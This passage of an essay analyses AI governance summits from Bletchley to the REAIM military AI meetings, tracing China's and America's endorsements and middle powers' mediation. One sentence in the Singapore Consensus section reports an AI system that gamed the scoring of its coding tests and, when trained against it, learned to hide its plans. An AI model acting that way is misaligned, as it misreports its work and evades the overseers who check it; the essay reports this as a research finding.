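The order of events rules out one suggested reason for keeping China out of Sunak's session, that it had refused to back the testing agreement. The plan to reserve the second day for like-minded countries was public a week earlier, and on the first day of the summit Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Neither government has established that China refused anything. The Chinese ministry would not say why it had not agreed, and there is no public record that Britain offered it the text.

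On the first day Wu called for a system of testing and assessment, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), so China had not rejected testing in principle. If China objected, it was probably to the partners or the terms. The participants wrote that governments would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which did little to encourage a rival to join.

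Wu's junior rank is a possible but weak explanation for his absence from the leaders' session, which included the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission. Places were not strictly limited to leaders. France had one although President Macron had stayed away, and the chair's summary refers to "world leaders and their deputies". Rank is an even weaker explanation for the silence about the ministerial meeting. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Komori Takuo, to that meeting, and his ministry published an account of his visit with his name in the title.

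Security better explains why the session was restricted. Participants discussed how to test models for dangers to national security and how to share the results. Garfinkel and Heim had expected smaller meetings to help with such subjects.

Britain may also have wanted to present a united front, which is compatible with the security motive. It called the group "like-minded", which is a political description. Choosing governments only by whether they could protect sensitive information might not have produced the same list. Dowden's remark supports both motives and does not distinguish between them.

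Neither motive explains why Britain kept quiet about the ministerial meeting if Wu was there. China had already spoken on the opening stage and endorsed the declaration, so its participation was public. Conservative MPs had attacked the invitation for weeks, and the simplest explanation is that ministers did not want a second day of pictures with a Chinese official. No British official has confirmed this inference. Staying quiet was a poor way to treat a guest whose cooperation Britain wanted, and Beijing had to correct the record the next day.

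### Bridge or ally?

A year later Singer (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Britain had acted as "a bridge between Washington and Beijing" by using its power to convene governments. He pointed out that China's leaders now regularly praised Bletchley's role in AI governance. He also reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China since the summit, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control.

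The praise shows that Beijing did not resent Britain over the second day. The growth in concern is harder to attribute to the summit, and Singer claims only that it came after Bletchley. Chinese scientists were already signing warnings about advanced AI before the summit, and models were improving quickly everywhere, which gave officials in Beijing other reasons to worry.

CSIS's commentary *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published soon after the summit, accepted that China's endorsement gave the two sides a common language, but doubted that Britain could act as an independent arbiter for long. Britain and the United States agree on most technology and security policy and have close research ties. They are also home to the vast majority of leading AI developers, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

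The division of sessions supports this doubt. Britain brought the United States and China together, then held its most substantive discussion with the United States and other friendly governments. A state can host in this way without being neutral, but it has more difficulty carrying proposals between the two sides, because China would reasonably assume that Washington had seen them first.

### Seoul repeats the leaders' group

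South Korea and Britain held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session online on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second (China Daily). CSIS had described South Korea as a credible steward of the process. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had called at Bletchley for a new AI organisation under the United Nations, which would have included China by default.

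The leaders' session was narrower. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all three official texts, lists ten countries and the EU. The same governments had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, where South Korea, a co-host in 2024, had been a guest.

The leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. In the declaration, they promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase with no counterpart at Bletchley. They also supported the code of conduct that the G7 had written without China. In the annex, they acknowledged the Bletchley testing agreement and set out plans to bring their testing methods closer together. To join, China would have had to accept much that other governments had already worked out.

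The ministers' statement had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU. The endorsers included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the Seoul statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers.

These lists show which governments endorsed each text, not which attended. South Korean officials said before the summit that China would not join the leaders' session but would send a representative to the ministers' meeting. China may therefore have attended the ministers' meeting even though it is not listed on the ministers' statement.

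### Why China endorsed none of the Seoul texts

The leaders' declaration was a text on democratic values from a group of American allies and partners. It was not meant for China to endorse, and China was not part of the session that adopted it.

The ministers' statement is harder to explain, because much of it suited China. Ministers did not use the phrase about democratic values. They described the severe dangers of models that help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human control. On weapons, they cited Security Council Resolution 1540, which China voted for in 2004 and which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Optimists had thought rivals could manage this kind of narrow cooperation.

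The statement also went into more depth than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised an increasing role for governments in promoting outside testing of dangerous models. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France. They also wanted AI safety institutes to share good practice and test data.

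China's choices at both summits are consistent with a simple account, in which it endorsed a description of the risks but held back when a text involved governments in testing models. A weakness of this account is that India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley but endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so government involvement in testing did not deter every country outside the Western group. Unlike most of those countries, China had a frontier industry to protect, and the statement would have applied directly to its companies.

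Li and Li (2024), two Chinese scholars writing in a state-backed outlet, offered a different explanation in *Can't leave China out of AI*. They wrote that China was not indifferent to safety but intended to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set global rules. They pointed to Shanghai's AI conference in July 2024, which focused on safety and governance for the first time, and to a Chinese-led UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries supported. China did have better options than in 2023, because it could set the agenda at its own conference and count on the support of many developing countries at the UN.

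Yet Li and Li also insist that others "must not" exclude China from setting norms for AI. This is in tension with their first claim, which treats staying out as China's own choice rather than someone else's. The complaint of exclusion has some force for the leaders' session. But if China was indeed in the room for the ministers' statement, choice better describes its absence from that text. Beijing gave no detailed public explanation, so nobody outside the two governments can say whether it would have endorsed a different draft.

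One Chinese company, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was among the 16 that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta and Samsung. Companies that had not already published frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models agreed to do so before the summit in France (the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. On paper, Zhipu promised more than any government did at either summit. The commitments were voluntary and each company would write its own limits, but the hosts had brought part of China's industry into a demanding agreement without the Chinese state.

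### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley meetings also created two lasting channels, and China's position differs greatly between them. China takes part in the scientific report, which it agreed to support in 2023.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report and provided its secretariat. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research on frontier AI and identifying gaps, without new research or policy recommendations. A panel of representatives from participating countries would advise the writers.

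An interim version of the report appeared days before the Seoul summit. Its panel had representatives from 30 countries, the UN and the EU (DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*). China's representative was Yi Zeng, who had chaired the roundtable at Bletchley. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao, one of the Chinese scientists who had called for tighter regulation before the Bletchley summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and the second followed in February 2026.

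The report's terms made it easy for rival governments to take part. It uses published research, so Chinese advisers learn nothing that isn't already public. It makes no recommendations, so no government has to defend its own policy against it. Because Bengio's team writes the report and advisers only comment on drafts, no single government can block a finding it dislikes.

Those terms also limit the report's effect. It commits no government to anything, and governments can read the same account of the risks and respond in opposite ways. Even so, its diplomatic effect was considerable. It gave China a regular place in a process that Britain had started, and Singer describes the UN's plan for its own scientific panel as building on the report.

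### The network of AI safety institutes

China does not belong to the network of institutes that test advanced models. Britain and the United States both announced institutes at the time of Bletchley, and in the Seoul annex the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The network launched six months later, at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, although Li and Li date the launch to Seoul.

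The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul annex but did not become members in their own right. Kenya became a member although it had not been in the leaders' session at Seoul.

In December 2025 the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The membership did not change. Britain and the United States had already removed the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

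At Bletchley, a Chinese participant, Yi Zeng, called for a network of AI safety institutes, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. A year later such a network existed, but it did not include China.

The security argument for leaving China out is stronger here than it was for the report. Institutes that test unreleased models may learn how to get past a model's safeguards or how far it can help someone make a weapon. A rival could use that knowledge, and companies might stop giving the institutes access if they thought the knowledge would reach Beijing. Singer, who favours engaging China, still advised Britain to check whether each technical exchange risked improving Chinese AI.

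Some of the network's work is less sensitive. At the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a joint test of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anybody could already download. They were comparing their methods. Differences between testers can make the same model look safe in one country and dangerous in another. Chinese testers could have joined such an exercise without seeing anything secret. Singer recommends similar measures from a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists, including emergency contacts between safety authorities and research on how to verify a developer's own safety tests.

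Middle powers could plausibly provide such a channel, since Singapore, South Korea and Britain all have working institutes and none is a superpower. The existing network is badly suited to this as long as countries must either join fully or stay out. Creating a separate group that includes China to test openly available models would follow Britain's approach at Bletchley, which let China into some sessions but not others.

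The table sets out what China attended and endorsed at the two summits.

| Session | Chinese presence | Public acknowledgement by the hosts | Chinese endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023: opening session and roundtables | Yes; Wu spoke and Yi Zeng chaired a roundtable | Yes, on stage and in the published list | Yes, the Bletchley Declaration |
| Bletchley, 2 November 2023: Sunak's leaders' session | Probably not; accounts conflict | China not listed | No, not the testing agreement |
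| Bletchley, 2 November 2023: ministerial meeting | Yes, according to China's science ministry | Britain declined to comment | Britain listed China as supporting the scientific report |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024: leaders' session, online | No | China not listed | No, neither the Seoul Declaration nor its annex |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024: ministerial session | Expected, according to South Korean officials | Officials mentioned it beforehand | No, not the ministers' statement |

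## Paris, Singapore and Gyeongju: three ways to bring the rivals together in 2025

In 2023 and 2024, hosts could count on the United States to endorse a summit text but were unsure about China. In Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, China endorsed the summit's statement and the United States refused. A host that wanted both countries to endorse the same text now had to persuade Washington as well as Beijing. Three hosts tried different methods that year. France offered a very broad agenda, Singapore brought together scientists, and South Korea took AI to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where both countries had been members for more than thirty years.

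### A broad agenda in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to stress opportunity over risk. Participants discussed investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. The agenda suited France, which was seeking investors and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS thought inviting so many governments made consensus much harder to reach.

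China sent a far more senior delegate to Paris than it had to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing was a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top decision-making bodies. He travelled at France's invitation as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister China sent to Bletchley, was missing from the group photograph on the summit's second day, whereas Zhang stood among the heads of state and government in the Paris photograph, which China Daily printed with *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025).

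The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. The signatories affirmed six priorities, including wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. They also launched a platform for public-interest AI projects and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

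The signatories gave safety one short paragraph and set out no plan for testing dangerous models. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity".

By signing the Paris text, China praised the Seoul summit, although it had endorsed none of the Seoul texts. It also acknowledged the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had led without China's participation. Beijing conceded little by doing so, because the Paris text did not involve governments in testing frontier models, the kind of commitment China had stayed out of at both earlier summits.

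Governments had little chance to change the statement at the summit itself. The EU's member states had finished approving it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025), so most of the bargaining must have taken place before Zhang and the other delegates arrived.

### The American refusal

Vice-President JD Vance, representing the United States, told the summit he had not come "to talk about AI safety" (R Street Institute, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). DW reported that he also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but a Press Association report published by LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), interpreted his remarks as urging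 other countries not to work with China on AI. This was a more serious problem than the missing signature for a middle power hoping to stay close to both rivals.

The United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. France had broadened the agenda beyond safety partly to interest developing countries, but this brought in passages that the United States would not accept. It might not have accepted a narrow text on safety either, given Vance's remarks on the subject.

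The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. But because the United States did not sign it, the signatories accounted for at most about a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

Beijing made use of the American absence. Cao argued in China Daily that the absence made Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. China also announced a body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though CSIS noted that it worked somewhat differently from the British and American ones.

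### Britain's reasons and its standing

Britain was the only other G7 member that refused to endorse the Paris statement. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Brazil, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all signed. Of the ten countries that had joined Britain's testing agreement at Bletchley, all but Britain and the United States endorsed the statement.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but that the text offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated both reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

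The complaint about security was fair, since ministers at Seoul had discussed thresholds for severe risk and models that could help terrorists, and the Paris text had nothing comparable. The complaint about governance was less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted as a success, was hardly clearer about who should govern AI or how. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

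Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* said Britain probably refused because it feared losing the Americans. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied this motive, saying, "This isn't about the US."

Britain's denial may be true. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its claim that national security was the priority. Canada, Japan and South Korea signed even though they also depend on the United States for defence, so the alliance did not force Britain to refuse. But an endorsement creates no legal obligation, so Britain could have signed and pursued its security concerns elsewhere, as it had with two separate texts at Bletchley.

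Whatever the motive, the refusal weakened Britain's claim to be a go-between. At Bletchley, Britain had persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same declaration. In Paris the two disagreed, and Britain sided with the United States. This gave officials in Beijing who already doubted Britain's independence from Washington another reason for doubt. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on AI safety.

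The harm was limited because Britain's technical roles did not depend on the Paris statement. It still provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which had Chinese advisers, and it later became coordinator of the network of testing institutes. But France now held the summit chair, India was due to take it next, and Britain had made itself less credible as a neutral drafter.

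The Paris result also raised doubts about the summits. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more of them and concentrating on existing international bodies. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) described the mood in Paris as "deregulatory fever". Safety researchers still met there, but mostly at side events.

### A meeting of scientists in Singapore

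In Singapore, a government agency hosted those researchers. On 26 April 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority held a one-day meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. It took place during the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference held there with some 8,500 participants.

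Singapore had worked with both rivals before. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) mentioned efforts to align Singapore's approach to AI governance with the American one, and a 2024 digital policy dialogue with China that covered AI safety. She accepted that Singapore might not make the most advanced chips or models, but said it could still choose to "contribute constructively". In an assessment of Singapore's AI policy, Harjani (2025) called navigating safely between China and the United States perhaps the country's most daunting challenge. A meeting of scientists is less risky for such a state than a summit, because neither superpower has to be seen conceding to the other.

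The planning committee had eight members: three at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Montreal research institute Mila, and one in Singapore. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the two from Mila. Chinese researchers therefore helped plan the document from the start. Experts had hoped for this before Bletchley, but the division of sessions there had made it difficult.

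The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials came from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Nobody was listed from an American federal agency or any of the large Chinese AI companies. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, but the participants were mostly researchers, company staff and officials, and they spoke in their individual capacities.

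The committee wrote a first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, universities and public bodies. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds, using written comments and the discussion in Singapore. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 8 May.

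### The research areas

The Singapore Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas. **Risk assessment** means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give only some people access to an AI model, then compare how well the two groups plan something like a biological attack. The paper also calls for better ways for outsiders to test models securely. Ideally, the tester would not see the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer would not see which tests the outsider ran. This would be valuable to rivals, who could let each other's experts check their models without handing them over.

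**Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result. Specifying behaviour precisely is hard. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide the plans.

**Control** concerns systems already in use. Researchers would develop ways to monitor a model and intervene when it misbehaves, track AI across the wider economy, and help society withstand disruption from AI.

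### Why scientists could agree

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the planning committee, told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He was not a neutral observer, since the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he works with, had urged governments not to sign the Paris statement. The attendees in Singapore had also come because they were interested in safety research, so their agreement doesn't show what AI developers in general believe, let alone governments.

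The document argues that rivals share some interests even while they compete. Song and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for findings that a developer gains by sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange information on aviation safety, and the contributors thought AI companies and countries could do the same with risk thresholds and some testing methods. A government that discovers that a new model could help criminals worldwide has good reason to warn other governments.

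The comparison with aircraft makers has a weakness. Boeing and Airbus work under regulators that can ground their planes, and both lose business when passengers are afraid to fly. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and either might see a military advantage in keeping a discovery to itself. The contributors acknowledged part of this problem, noting that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

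The document's scope also made agreement easier. The contributors left out policy research, so they did not have to decide who should regulate AI, whether export controls were justified or which models a government might ban. They did not have to agree on how great the danger was either, because someone who thinks a risk is small can still support research to measure it. They recorded that experts differ widely on whether people could lose control of AI within several years, which some think implausible and others likely.

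The contributors did not commit anyone else either. A government that endorses a declaration has to explain it to legislators and allies, and may fear that others will hold it to the wording. A professor from Tsinghua and an engineer from OpenAI could approve a list of research problems without asking what their governments would do about it. This made the text easier to write, but is also the main reason it has little direct effect on either government.

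### The second Singapore meeting

Singapore repeated the exercise on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The contributors included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and also from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. No large Chinese companies had contributed to the first edition. American federal agencies were again absent.

The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth research area. Incidents had become more common, and the contributors concluded that prevention was not enough. They also wanted developers to test models for the worst misuse before releasing them openly, because others can easily remove the safeguards. At Bletchley, China's vice-minister had argued for open release. Researchers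 and company staff from both countries now treated managing its dangers as a shared interest.

Another of their priorities was research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they were honouring a commitment without revealing commercial secrets. This bears on Liz Truss's earlier doubt about whether China would keep its word, because a future agreement would depend less on trust if the hardware worked.

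Bengio and colleagues still say the Consensus is "not a policy document", although they added a guide that sorts the research by policy area. They also observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They say developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use these methods, but scientists meeting in Singapore cannot provide those incentives.

Singapore has tried to carry the work further. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by Singaporean officials, presents the Consensus as a common language for governments in Southeast Asia, where Singapore chairs a regional working group on AI governance. At the 2026 meeting, Minister Josephine Teo welcomed offers of money for the research projects (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). These are real results for a small state, but they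 fall well short of changing American or Chinese policy.

### South Korea takes AI to APEC

In 2025 South Korea chaired APEC, whose 21 members include the United States and China. Because both were already members, South Korea didn't have to decide whether to invite them, just as when it hosted the G20 summit in Seoul in 2010. Neither rival could see the other's presence as a favour from the host.

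APEC leaders met in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November under President Lee Jae Myung. They adopted a general declaration, a framework on ageing and other demographic changes, and the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative for 2026 to 2030. Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues* called the initiative APEC's first agreement on AI cooperation.

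The AI text is mainly about the economy. The leaders began by recognising that AI could "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" through innovation, productivity and competitiveness (APEC, 2025). They wanted AI to raise living standards and help solve problems the region shares. APEC announced two purposes for the initiative: to bring about a successful "AI transformation" among members and to build AI skills and capacity at all levels. These purposes did not include preventing catastrophic misuse of frontier models, the main subject at Bletchley.

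The leaders of all 21 members, including the United States and China, approved the text, according to MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025). But Trump missed the leaders' portion of the meeting, which left Xi as the most powerful leader in the room. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that Xi used the occasion to promote the world AI organisation that China had proposed in July. APEC's fixed membership meant that both rivals were invited, but it did not guarantee that both leaders would attend.

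South Korea proposed the initiative, according to the MLex headline, and Lee promoted it under the slogan "AI for All", as reported in Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025). South Korea also chaired the meeting that approved it. This is good evidence that Seoul put AI on the agenda and saw its project through, but weaker evidence of mediation, because it does not show that South Korean drafters persuaded either rival to accept something it had opposed. The rivals may have needed little persuasion to accept a text about growth and skills.

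The subject and setting of the Gyeongju text better explain why the United States accepted it after refusing the one in Paris than the vocabulary does. Washington had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI" in Paris, yet Manila Bulletin described the Gyeongju commitments as using AI to help drive "inclusive and sustainable growth". The Paris signatories tied their statement to United Nations plans for governing AI. APEC is an economic forum that the United States had helped to found, and its members were discussing how to profit from AI, which was close to what Vance had said he wanted to discuss.

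### What each method gained and left out

| Method | United States | China | Gained | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris: a broad agenda | Attended, refused to endorse | Endorsed | 58 countries behind one text, many of them developing | American endorsement; any plan to test dangerous models |
| Singapore: a meeting of scientists | Researchers and company staff | Researchers in 2025, company staff as well in 2026 | A detailed agenda for safety research | Policy; commitments by governments |
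| Gyeongju: a body with both rivals as members | Accepted | Accepted | One text on AI with both governments behind it | Severe risks as a stated purpose; countries outside APEC |

The American and Chinese governments did not agree on how to handle the most dangerous models in any of the three cases. They agreed in Gyeongju when the subject was economic growth. In Singapore, experts from both countries agreed on how to study the dangers, but nobody there was negotiating for either government. The Bletchley declaration remained the exception, and it dated from an American administration that wanted to talk about safety.

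The Singapore and Gyeongju methods complement each other. Scientists can work out a safety measure in detail, such as a way to test models without revealing their secrets, and a body like APEC can give governments a place to adopt it. Teo hoped in 2025 that the scientists' work would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later. But officials would still have to accept the measure, and they would ask what it would cost their own companies and whether it would help the other side.

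APEC also leaves out much of the world. Its members include Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not Britain, India, Brazil, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates or any European Union country. A government outside the forum cannot use it to mediate between the United States and China, even if it has good relations with both.

A chair's influence also lasts only a year. China succeeded South Korea as APEC chair in 2026, the first year of the five-year initiative South Korea had written, and hosted APEC's meetings on digital policy and AI in Shanghai that July. Ministers carrying out the initiative agreed to work together on data breaches, online fraud and child safety, and supported open-source AI with security safeguards, according to CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*.

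## Summits on military AI, from The Hague in 2023 to A Coruña in 2026

A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with AI in the armed forces, where it can sort intelligence, recommend targets, manage supplies or guide a weapon. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, and the United States and China both endorsed its text. The United States also endorsed the text of the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the text of the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

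### Joining by choice or deciding by consensus

For more than ten years, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, have debated lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. REAIM covers these weapons and other military uses of AI, such as software that advises commanders.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. At a REAIM summit, by contrast, the hosts produce a text and each government chooses whether to endorse it, so no government can stop the others from doing so.

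The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 showed how requiring consensus can delay a decision. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and four other states led a push for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The members settled for two more years of expert drafting and postponed deciding whether the result would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

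An advantage of consensus is that any text agreed this way has the support of both Russia and the United States, whereas Russia has not supported any REAIM text. According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), a Dutch chair persuaded all 128 states in September 2026 to accept a document that could lead to global rules.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes REAIM as an initiative of middle powers, although the Netherlands is also an EU member. The format suits such states because they can hold a conference and write a text without a superpower's permission. According to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, the United States put forward its own framework at The Hague in 2023, while China recommended working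 through the UN. This left a gap for a Dutch and South Korean text that belonged to neither superpower.

The founders were not neutral, however. Both are American allies, and TechSpot reported that they did not invite Russia to the first summit.

### The Hague, February 2023

About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Representatives of more than 80 countries took part, according to Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*

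The Call to Action that governments endorsed has 25 points. They agreed that humans should remain responsible for decisions when armed forces use AI, but promised little in practical terms. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) says the listed countries underlined the need to put responsible use "higher on the political agenda" and to promote initiatives that help. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters that critics complained the text ignored AI-guided drones and the danger that an AI could escalate a conflict.

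Counts of endorsers differ slightly. Courthouse News reported 60 on the day, and Sterling reported more than 60. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. Reuters' report from The Hague named China as a signatory, and RSIS also lists it as one. A 2026 Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes the endorsers of both texts as "excluding China", which is incorrect for The Hague.

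### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain on 9 and 10 September 2024, four months after its summit on civilian AI. Representatives of 96 countries attended and 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to South Korean foreign ministry figures in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The United States endorsed it. About 30 of the countries present, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

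The Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action. It singles out five military uses for particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and systems that support combat decisions. It encourages effective legal reviews and exchanges of good practice between states, and it rules out transferring responsibility from people to machines. It also says that work on responsible AI should not hamper innovation. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) gives the full text.

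The Seoul text was more demanding than the one from The Hague but received about as many endorsements, although more demanding texts usually receive fewer. However, China, which had endorsed the Hague text, did not endorse the Seoul one.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

China objected mainly to the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The passage, at the end of the fifth point, calls for "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

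The drafters worded the sentence for several audiences. The word "sovereign" is meant to reassure nuclear-armed states that nobody else would gain a say in their decisions. The sentence ends with a statement that it does not affect the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. This helps governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons and might worry about appearing to accept their use under human supervision.

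"Informing and executing" is the demanding part of the sentence because it requires human control over more than the order to launch. "Informing" covers whatever the leader relies on, such as software that interprets radar data and warns of incoming missiles, and "executing" covers how the order reaches the forces. A government that accepts the sentence has to think about human control at every critical step, and a rival could question it about its secret systems.

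According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had already disclosed that Beijing had refused a similar commitment, so the hosts had reason to expect trouble over the passage. They kept it and retained the support of the United States.

Two months later, China accepted a narrower version. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the decision but not the actions that inform and execute it. Beijing evidently did not object to the principle itself. But the setting had also changed, because Xi was dealing directly with the American president instead of joining a text from a summit that American allies had hosted. The two cases don't show whether the wording or the setting mattered more.

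The Blueprint acknowledged an American-led declaration on military AI, which may have been another obstacle to China's endorsement. It was probably not decisive, because China endorsed the Paris statement five months later even though that statement mentioned the G7's Hiroshima process.

### A Coruña, February 2026

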